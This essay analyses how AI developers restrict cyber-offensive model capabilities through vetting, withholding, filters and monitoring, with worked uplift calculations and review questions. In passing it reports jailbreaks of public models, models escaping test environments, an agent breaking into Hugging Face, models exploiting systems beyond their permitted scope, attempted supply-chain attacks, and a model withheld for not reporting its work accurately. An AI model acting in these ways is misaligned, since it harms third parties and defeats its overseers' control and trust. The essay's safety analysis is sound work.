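A criminal who takes over a defender's account gets all the access that vetting was meant to deny them. Since September 1, OpenAI has required hardware security keys for all individual Daybreak accounts. A hardware key responds only to the real website, so a fake login page can't collect anything that works there. Organisations could meet OpenAI's earlier rule by attesting that their own login systems resist phishing.

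Software usually connects to a model with an API key, a long password that anyone can use if it leaks. Anthropic has given Defense Access customers until December 15 to stop using these keys and adopt phishing-resistant login. Until then, each key expires after seven days. Anthropic recommends replacing the keys with workload identity federation, in which a program proves its identity to a trusted service and receives a short-lived credential.

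OpenAI added IP allowlisting for high-risk tools in Daybreak Red, according to Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?*. With allowlisting, the service accepts requests only from approved network addresses, so someone who steals a login can't use it without also getting into the customer's network.

These measures are sound, judging by how they work rather than by published results from these programmes. But they might not have stopped the April leak of Mythos Preview, which reportedly involved an Anthropic contractor.

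### Insiders, and models that exceed their instructions

An employee of an approved company can pass every login check and then attack someone. Both developers prohibit this, and OpenAI requires legal attestations, but only monitoring can reveal it. Anthropic therefore requires verified users to accept data retention so it can look for misuse and identify bad actors. Customers who access Claude through Google's cloud must turn on data sharing with Anthropic for each model and location they use.

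The monitoring has a gap because organisations already exempt from data retention for Fable or Mythos models can also use the programme with no retention. On Amazon Bedrock, a service for running other companies' models, only exempt customers can join. Anthropic says this is because Bedrock doesn't yet support human review of automated safety flags, which the programme normally requires. As a result, Anthropic can't later review the traffic of customers who get looser filters on Bedrock. Anthropic plans to close part of this gap with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which will let eligible customers store the data in cloud systems they control.

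There is little public evidence that monitoring catches insiders. The group that got into Mythos Preview reportedly still had access two weeks later. For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI has added monitoring and requires more frequent checks with its own systems when a request involves high-risk behaviour. It is too early to tell whether these measures will work better.

A permissive model can also do harm when its user has good intentions. A tester might ask it to attack one server, and it might break into another. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes the new model as trained to stay "within the scope that researchers set". In OpenAI's tests without its standing instructions for deployment, the model avoided exploiting services outside the permitted scope 99.93% of the time, compared with 94.49% for the older GPT-5.6-Cyber. With those instructions, the new model did so 100% of the time.

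This is the best evidence for any of the safeguards on verified access, though OpenAI ran the tests itself. OpenAI had also trained GPT-6 Cyber on a simulation of the Hugging Face break-in, so the model may do worse in situations that don't resemble its training. OpenAI advises customers to isolate the model from sensitive systems and to use a mode that reviews risky actions before they run.

### Passing access on to customers

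An approved company could resell its access, or build a product that lets strangers send requests to the model. In June, OpenAI's rules for Trusted Access for Cyber banned resale and any use by outside customers. OpenAI also told companies to keep a separate workspace for internal security work, so that requests from a public app couldn't reach the less restricted model.

OpenAI has since widened an official exception for selected partners. In August it allowed companies including Accenture, IBM, CrowdStrike, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks to build the models into security products and managed services. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* argues that such partners already know their customers' systems and can judge which flaws matter. This extends protection to companies that would never apply for access themselves, but OpenAI relies on the partners to control the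 end users.

Anthropic has been stricter. It accepts applications for managed services, where the approved company's staff operate the model and customers see only finished work. The penetration testers in the earlier example could give a hospital a report or patched code, but hospital staff could not prompt the model or read its raw output. Anthropic isn't yet reviewing applications for products that customers operate themselves, even if those products hide the model's output.

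Anthropic's Claude Security shows how a restricted product can work. According to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 Access for AI-Assisted Security Audits*, Mythos 5 examines the customer's code but returns only certain outputs, such as a flaw or a patch. It rejects requests to steal data. The customer gets much of the benefit of a strong model without being able to direct it freely, so the developer has less need to know who the customer is. A customer could still misuse a report about someone else's code, so it matters whose code the product accepts.

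### Defenders who are refused or left out

Strict vetting excludes some honest applicants. Anthropic may reject an applicant because it can't verify them, because their main business isn't defence, or because they mostly serve military, intelligence or police customers. It also considers whether local laws could force an organisation to hand over its access. These concerns are reasonable, but they could count against a hospital or power company because of the country it operates in, which it can't change.

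Foreign organisations face a further hurdle in joining Anthropic's highest tier, because the US government helps review every new applicant. This review could prevent another dispute like the one over the South Korean telecommunications company, but it gives one government a say in which foreign companies can use the strongest defensive tools. Anthropic says it is working with the government to approve more organisations abroad.

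Anthropic offers individuals only Defense Access, and they need a paid plan to get it. A freelance researcher who earns money by finding and reporting flaws may need to write exploits to prove them, but can't apply for Red Team Access. OpenAI's stated policy is more open, since individuals can apply for both Daybreak tiers. Google gives priority to governments, healthcare providers and telecommunications companies.

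TechCrunch reports that some researchers complain the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models without guardrails. The complaint is strongest for exploit writing. GLM-5.3 refused none of the tasks in Irregular's tests, so refusing a vetted defender something that GLM-5.3 does for anyone adds little security. The complaint is weaker for tasks that OpenAI's models can do and no open-weight model can, because mistakenly approving an attacker could give them a new ability.

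Developers also try to help defenders who never get direct access. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced $35 million in model credits for organisations that help open-source maintainers secure their software. OpenAI has announced a $1 billion initiative for professionals who protect critical infrastructure, and says it is using much of its computing power to find and patch open-source flaws for free. It gave maintainers 304 critical findings from its work on Linux, along with candidate patches.

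These efforts reach people whom an application form would miss, but a small company with flaws in its own private software still has to apply, buy a product or hire an approved firm. OpenAI says thousands of security professionals take part in Daybreak, far fewer than the number of defenders Anthropic thinks will need such tools.

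## Choosing and combining the gates

Before choosing a gate, a developer has to decide which threats it should stop. Withholding, suppression and filters each work against different threats, and some get past all three. The table covers each gate on its own, assuming that vetted users get the full model with few restrictions.

| Threat | Withholding the strong model | Suppressing its cyber skill | Refusals and filters |
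|---|---|---|---|
| Casual misuse: someone asks for an exploit or pastes in a known jailbreak | Prevents it, because the person can't reach the strong model | Prevents whatever the weights can no longer do, however the person asks | Prevent most of it, because filters recognise plain requests and many published tricks |
| A skilled and patient attacker | Prevents attacks by prompting; the attacker needs a leak or an account | Prevents quick success, but notes, tools and retries can replace some of the missing skill | Delay it; a new jailbreak can reach the model's full ability |
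| A stolen vetted account | Prevents nothing, because the account opens the withheld model | Prevents nothing if vetted users get the full version | Prevent little, because the developer has relaxed them for that account |
| Theft of the weights | Prevents nothing once a thief has a copy | Limits what a thief gains from the public version, but not from the full one | Prevent nothing: the filters stay on the developer's servers, and further training removes the refusals |
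| An open-weight rival | Buys time until the rival catches up | Buys time in the same way, since the rival may not suppress anything | Prevent nothing once the rival catches up, because attackers can use its model instead |
| The model's own unrequested actions | Keeps the model away from the public's systems, but not out of trouble in the developer's own tests | Limits the damage, because a less skilled model can break into fewer systems | Can stop a harmful step, but developers often test with them off |

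Withholding works best against people who can only type prompts. None of the gates does much against a stolen account, stolen weights or a rival's free model, so a developer needs other protections for those cases.

### Threats that need other protections

The risk from stolen accounts grows with the number of routes to the restricted model. TechRadar's *The waitlist is not the control*, an opinion piece for companies that buy cyber models, argues that a waitlist controls who joins a programme but not whether their access is safe. A model can be officially restricted while support staff, contractors and partner companies can still reach it. The reported leak of Mythos Preview, which involved a contractor, fits this description. The article advises customers to trace every route before they connect a cyber model to their own code and logs.

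To protect against theft of the weights, developers have to secure the computers that hold them. Help Net Security reported in August that OpenAI began encrypting model weights more strongly and restricting network access while developing Astra. Anthropic has set up restricted computing environments for its most sensitive weights and is replacing some outside software with its own. It has also fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to Business Today. That number is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the issues were or how many remain.

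Competing open-weight models limit how long any gate can be effective. On June 2, Anthropic expected many other developers to have models like Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, and warned that they could release them without safeguards against misuse. Less than three months later, GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos Preview at browser exploits, though that is only one model and one skill. In August, OpenAI described some open-weight cyber models as only a few months behind the frontier, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment* (2026).

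OpenAI executives refer to a "defenders window", which Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, describes as a limited period in which defenders can strengthen important systems before powerful attack skills become widespread. In its policy paper *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI asks governments to help put advanced AI into defenders' hands during this period. A gate that delays the spread of attack skills by four months helps little if defenders spend that time waiting for access.

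Gates against misuse help least when nobody asked for the attack, as in the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI responded to the break-in mainly by strengthening containment and monitoring. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI restructured its research systems to cut them off from the internet, and has teams of its strongest models try to escape. Finance.ua's *OpenAI представила GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI monitors Astra's full sequence of actions when outside customers use it with tools.

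Some of the protection has to come from the model's own training. Finance.ua reports that in a test OpenAI built after the Hugging Face incident, Astra never went beyond the permitted target, while GPT-5.6 Sol without safeguards went beyond it in 48% of cases. This is a large improvement, but OpenAI ran the test itself and modelled it on one incident. Socket reported that Astra attempted supply-chain attacks on open-source maintainers in other testing, so the perfect score doesn't show that Astra stays within permitted limits in general.

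### A worked comparison

Invented numbers make the choice between withholding and filtering easier to understand. Suppose that on a scale of cyber ability, free tools score 40, the developer's weaker model scores 50 and its strong model scores 80. Uplift is the score of whatever the attacker manages to use, minus the score of free tools.

If the developer releases only the weaker model, and the strong one is completely out of reach, an attacker gains 10 points:

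50 − 40 = 10

Now suppose the developer releases the strong model behind a filter, which sends dangerous requests to the weaker model. The filter fails 5% of the time, and the attacker then gets the strong model's full ability, which is 40 points above free tools. The average uplift is

0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 40 = 11.5

Finally, suppose the developer withholds the strong model and offers the public the weaker one, but there is a 1% chance that the strong model leaks to the attacker. The average uplift is

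0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × 40 = 10.3

The table also shows the results if free tools improve to 50.

| What the developer does | Average uplift, free tools at 40 | Worst case | Average uplift, free tools at 50 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Releases the weaker model; the strong one can't leak | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Releases the strong model behind a filter | 11.5 | 40 | 1.5 | 30 |
| Withholds the strong model, with a 1% chance of a leak | 10.3 | 40 | 0.3 | 30 |

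With free tools at 40, filtering and withholding have the same worst case. An attacker can reach it with the right prompt if the capability is only filtered, but needs a stolen account, a careless contractor or a copy of the weights if it is withheld. Even a perfect jailbreak of the public model then yields only 10 points, so separation limits what a failed prompt filter can expose.

A better filter fails less often, but each failure exposes just as much. If the developer cut the failure rate from 5% to 1%, the filter's average would fall to 10.3, the same as for withholding, but its worst case would still be 40. The averages favour withholding here only because the example assumes leaks are less likely than filter failures. A developer with good filters and careless partners could find that the averages favour the filter.

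When free tools reach 50, the weaker model no longer adds anything, and the worst case falls to 30. The difference between filtering and withholding is still 1.2 points, because free tools only match what the public model already offered. Once they pass the weaker model, the gates start to matter less. With free tools at 70, even an ungated strong model would add only 10 points, which is the most any gate could prevent, and at 80 it would add nothing.

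### What the averages hide

A failure rate of 5% could mean that every attacker has a 5% chance of success, or that, out of 1,000 attackers, 50 experts always succeed and the other 950 always fail. The average uplift is 11.5 in both cases, but the second is worse because the people who get the strong model are also the ones best able to use it. The tests of Fable 5 were closer to the second case, since known jailbreaks failed while expert testers got some answers within hours.

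The result also depends on whether the 5% failure rate applies to each request, each conversation or each attacker. If it applies to each request, an attacker who makes 14 independent tries has a 51% chance of getting through, and the expected uplift from the best answer is about 25 points instead of 11.5. A developer who publishes a failure rate without specifying this leaves out information needed to estimate the risk.

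Leaks are distributed differently from filter failures. Of 1,000 attackers, the filter in the example lets about 50 through at any time. With a 1% chance of a leak, most likely none of them gets the strong model, but all of them can if someone posts the weights online. The developer can repair the filter but can't recall the weights. Two options with nearly the same average can therefore need very different emergency plans.

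Harm may not rise in proportion to ability either. The 30 points between the weaker model and the strong one might be the difference between crashing a browser and taking control of it, as was roughly the case for Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5. An attacker with 40 points of uplift could then do far more than four times the damage of one with 10.

Finally, the calculation includes only the uplift to attackers. It leaves out what ordinary customers lose when the developer withholds the strong model, the flaws that defenders could have fixed with it, and the hours programmers lose to false alarms. A developer who compared gates on uplift alone would always choose the most restrictive one.

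### Using more than one gate

Because the gates fail in different ways, combining them can help more than perfecting one. In the example, suppose the developer withholds the strong model and also puts a filter on the weaker public one. When that filter works, the attacker is left with free tools and gains nothing. If it fails 5% of the time and free tools score 40, the average uplift from the public model falls from 10 points to 0.5. Adding the 1% chance of a leak brings the total to about 0.9:

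0.99 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 40 ≈ 0.9

Suppression can complement a filter on a strong public model. Suppose training reduces the strong model's cyber score from 80 to 60 but leaves its other skills intact. Without a filter, every attacker gains 20 points, which is more than the average gain from the original strong model with a filter. Adding the filter to the suppressed model lowers the average gain to 10.5 points, and a jailbreak can expose at most 20 points instead of 40. Partial suppression can therefore be useful even if it would be inadequate by itself, provided the skill really is gone and customers lose little else.

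These figures hold only if the gates fail independently, which they sometimes don't. Someone who steals a vetted account gets past both withholding and the stricter public filters at once. A developer should therefore also use protections that don't depend on the account's status, such as monitoring the account's activity.

thezvi doubts that the finer gates can work at all. In June, thezvi, in *AI #173*, argued that a developer can't separate offensive from defensive coding skill finely enough. Either the filters have to let similar requests through, or the developer has to take away much of the model's ability to code. The false alarms after Fable 5's repair support this argument. But Opus 5's looser filters still blocked exploit writing. A filter doesn't need to separate all attack from all defence. It can be worth having if it blocks the tasks that add the most uplift and allows most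 of the ones that defenders need.

A developer can also use the gates in sequence. When a new model is far ahead of free tools and nobody has thoroughly tested the filters, withholding the model is safer because it gives the developer time to test them and defenders time to patch. When expert testers can no longer get complete attacks past the filters, the developer can release the model more widely, while leaving targeted exploit training out of the public version. As free tools catch up on a task, the developer can set the filters to allow it, since blocking it would then mostly inconvenience honest users.

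In this sequence, commercial pressure may lead a developer to declare its filters good enough too early. The developer can reduce this risk by publishing the standard the filters must meet before it tests them. With such a standard, outsiders could have checked what changed in the week between Anthropic's June statement that its safeguards weren't ready and the release of Fable 5.

### Whether developers rely on separation

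The 2026 releases could suggest that developers now treat separation between models as the main control and filters as a supplement. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview in April because it didn't trust its safeguards. OpenAI has trained a series of cyber models for vetted defenders, most recently GPT-6 Cyber. Neither company would have needed to keep a model from the public if filters were enough.

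But both companies have since put their most dangerous general models behind refusals and filters. Anthropic's public Fable 5 has the same weights as the restricted Mythos 5. OpenAI rated Astra Critical but released it to ordinary subscribers, saying that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm for release", according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra As AI Race Intensifies*. If OpenAI considered separation the real control, it would have kept Astra's weights for vetted users.

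GPT-6 Cyber is weaker evidence for using separate models than its name suggests. Riley (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*, calls it "an Astra model", and the public Astra already has much of its cyber capability. OpenAI also says it detects misuse and blocks high-risk activity on GPT-6 Cyber itself, so even there it doesn't rely on separation alone.

An independent survey gives a similar picture. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, published in August, covers cyberattacks as well as biological and other weapons. It describes five current safeguards:

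- filtering the data used in pretraining
- later training, which includes teaching a model to refuse
- monitoring
- access control
- tests before release, which inform decisions about the other safeguards

Separate models are not a category of their own, though a restricted model could count as access control.

### OpenAI's layers

OpenAI has described its approach as layered for some time. In October 2025, its *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) called classifiers a long-standing "primary layer of defense" for its own and other language models. That December, as it prepared for models with High cyber capability, the company planned to reduce risk through a "layered safety stack", according to Coulton (2025), in *OpenAI*.

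*Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, November 18, 2026) applies the same idea to the whole life of a model. It describes four layers of protection, including training the model to behave as intended, isolating it in sandboxes, and monitoring it. OpenAI says it uses several layers to "reduce dependence on any single safeguard". If one fails, another may prevent the harm, limit it or alert someone who can intervene.

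Each layer matters more at some stages than at others. During training, OpenAI is less sure how a model will behave, so it relies more on sandboxes and monitoring. As more people gain access, the model's own behaviour and the controls built around it become more important. The model must pass a safety review before each new stage. OpenAI now monitors frontier models in most internal and external settings, including all internal settings where the models use tools.

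The post is good evidence that OpenAI doesn't rely on one control, but weaker evidence about how it prevents misuse, because it responds mainly to the Hugging Face incident. Sandboxes and checks on a model's behaviour are sensible answers to that incident, but they don't stop the model from giving an exploit to a customer who asks for one. OpenAI relies on refusals, filters and vetting to prevent that, as its cyber releases show.

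The post also mentions that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra. According to ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model didn't meet the company's standard for staying within its authorised scope or for telling users what work it had done. OpenAI was worried about what the model might do by itself rather than how attackers might use it, so the decision is weak evidence of which gate OpenAI prefers against attackers.

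### Anthropic's pause and its delay

On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay saying that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models and postponed training its next one.

The release pause concerns filters. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes a passage in which Amodei writes that Anthropic will hold back general releases until it can improve its misuse classifiers, which the company had found "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". The pause has delayed some launches, and the passage gives no end date.

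Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company did this mainly to secure model weights and improve the model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend. Amodei said that no security incident had caused the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary. Anthropic is moving well over 100 people from technical teams into security, alignment and monitoring, while smaller research projects continue.

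CyberScoop's article opens by conflating the two decisions, saying that Anthropic is delaying a model's public release by six weeks. The passage it quotes doesn't support this, and Scripps News reports the decisions separately. Six weeks is the minimum delay for a training run and doesn't mean the classifiers will be ready by January.

The pause shows that Anthropic is again withholding models because its filters fall short. It made better classifiers the condition for a general release, which implies that it doesn't consider separation the permanent control. It treated Mythos Preview the same way, releasing the comparable Fable 5 once it had new filters.

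Amodei doesn't say in the quoted passage which classifiers fell short, and Anthropic also uses classifiers against biological misuse, so cyber may not have been the main problem. He is describing his own company's decisions in an essay that presents the company as an example to the industry. But delaying products is expensive, which makes his statement more credible than a general promise to be careful.

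Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether someone can misuse a model for a cyberattack depends on the safeguards its developers put in place and on how they test them. He doesn't treat separate models as the answer, and his proposals for legislation start with risk assessments and independent testing, which would apply to any gate.

### Google, Meta and xAI

Google uses both separate models and filters. It gives selected partners special Gemini models for cyber defence, and offers the public its general models behind guardrails. The guardrails on an older public model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, were weak enough for FAR.AI to find a cheap universal jailbreak.

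FAR.AI broke xAI's Grok 4.5 even more cheaply. That suggests xAI's filters are weak, but it doesn't suggest that xAI relies on something else. Meta's approach is even less clear. CyberScoop lists Meta among the companies whose models escaped test environments during the summer, but those escapes were failures of containment, not of a public gate. It is not known what Meta and xAI mainly rely on to control cyber capability, so conclusions about "developers" apply to Anthropic and OpenAI, with some supporting evidence from Google.

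The claim that separation is the real control is only partly right for those three companies. Anthropic relied on separation for about nine weeks in the spring and is relying on it again while improving its classifiers. OpenAI gives vetted defenders separate weights with more skill and fewer refusals. But refusals and filters, backed by monitoring, have been the main safeguard on most of the dangerous skill in public models since June. Exceptions for defenders have depended on vetting, whichever weights they received.

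### Questions for an outside reviewer

An outside reviewer can't assume that a test result would have changed the developer's decision. Amodei wants the law to require independent testing and evaluators who work inside the companies, and Anthropic has already brought in outside groups such as METR and SecureBio. thezvi supports these ideas in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* but thinks a company could game a required risk report. He also writes that evaluators haven't received the full employee-like access the companies promised, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property.

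A reviewer should therefore ask questions that have specific, checkable answers:

- Do the public and vetted users get the same weights? If not, how far apart do the two models score when both have their safeguards off? A small difference means that separation is doing little, whatever the products are called.
- How far does the model exceed the best tool an attacker can get today? The comparison should include recent open-weight models and should measure complete exploits as well as finding flaws.
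- What does a user reach when the filter fails? It could be one answer or the full ability of the strong model. The reviewer should also ask how many hours skilled testers needed to get a single answer and a whole attack, and whether they could automate their attempts.
- If the developer says it reduced a skill, has it compared the model with one that never had the reduction? Has it tried to restore the skill with notes, tools and further training?
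- How often do the filters interrupt programmers and security staff, as opposed to users on average?
- Who can reach the restricted model, including contractors, cloud providers and the staff of partner companies? How quickly did the developer notice the last unauthorised use, or a simulated one?
- Where are the weights, who can copy them, and what will the developer do if someone does? This question applies to public models as well.
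- What has the model done without being asked? Incidents from internal tests count, and so do the results of attempts to break out of the containment now in use.
- What result would have stopped the release, and did the developer write it down before testing? The reviewer should also know who chose the testers and what the developer kept from them.
- When will the developer check the gate again? The next model, a new jailbreak or a stronger open-weight rival can each make the old answers wrong, so a fixed yearly review would be too slow.
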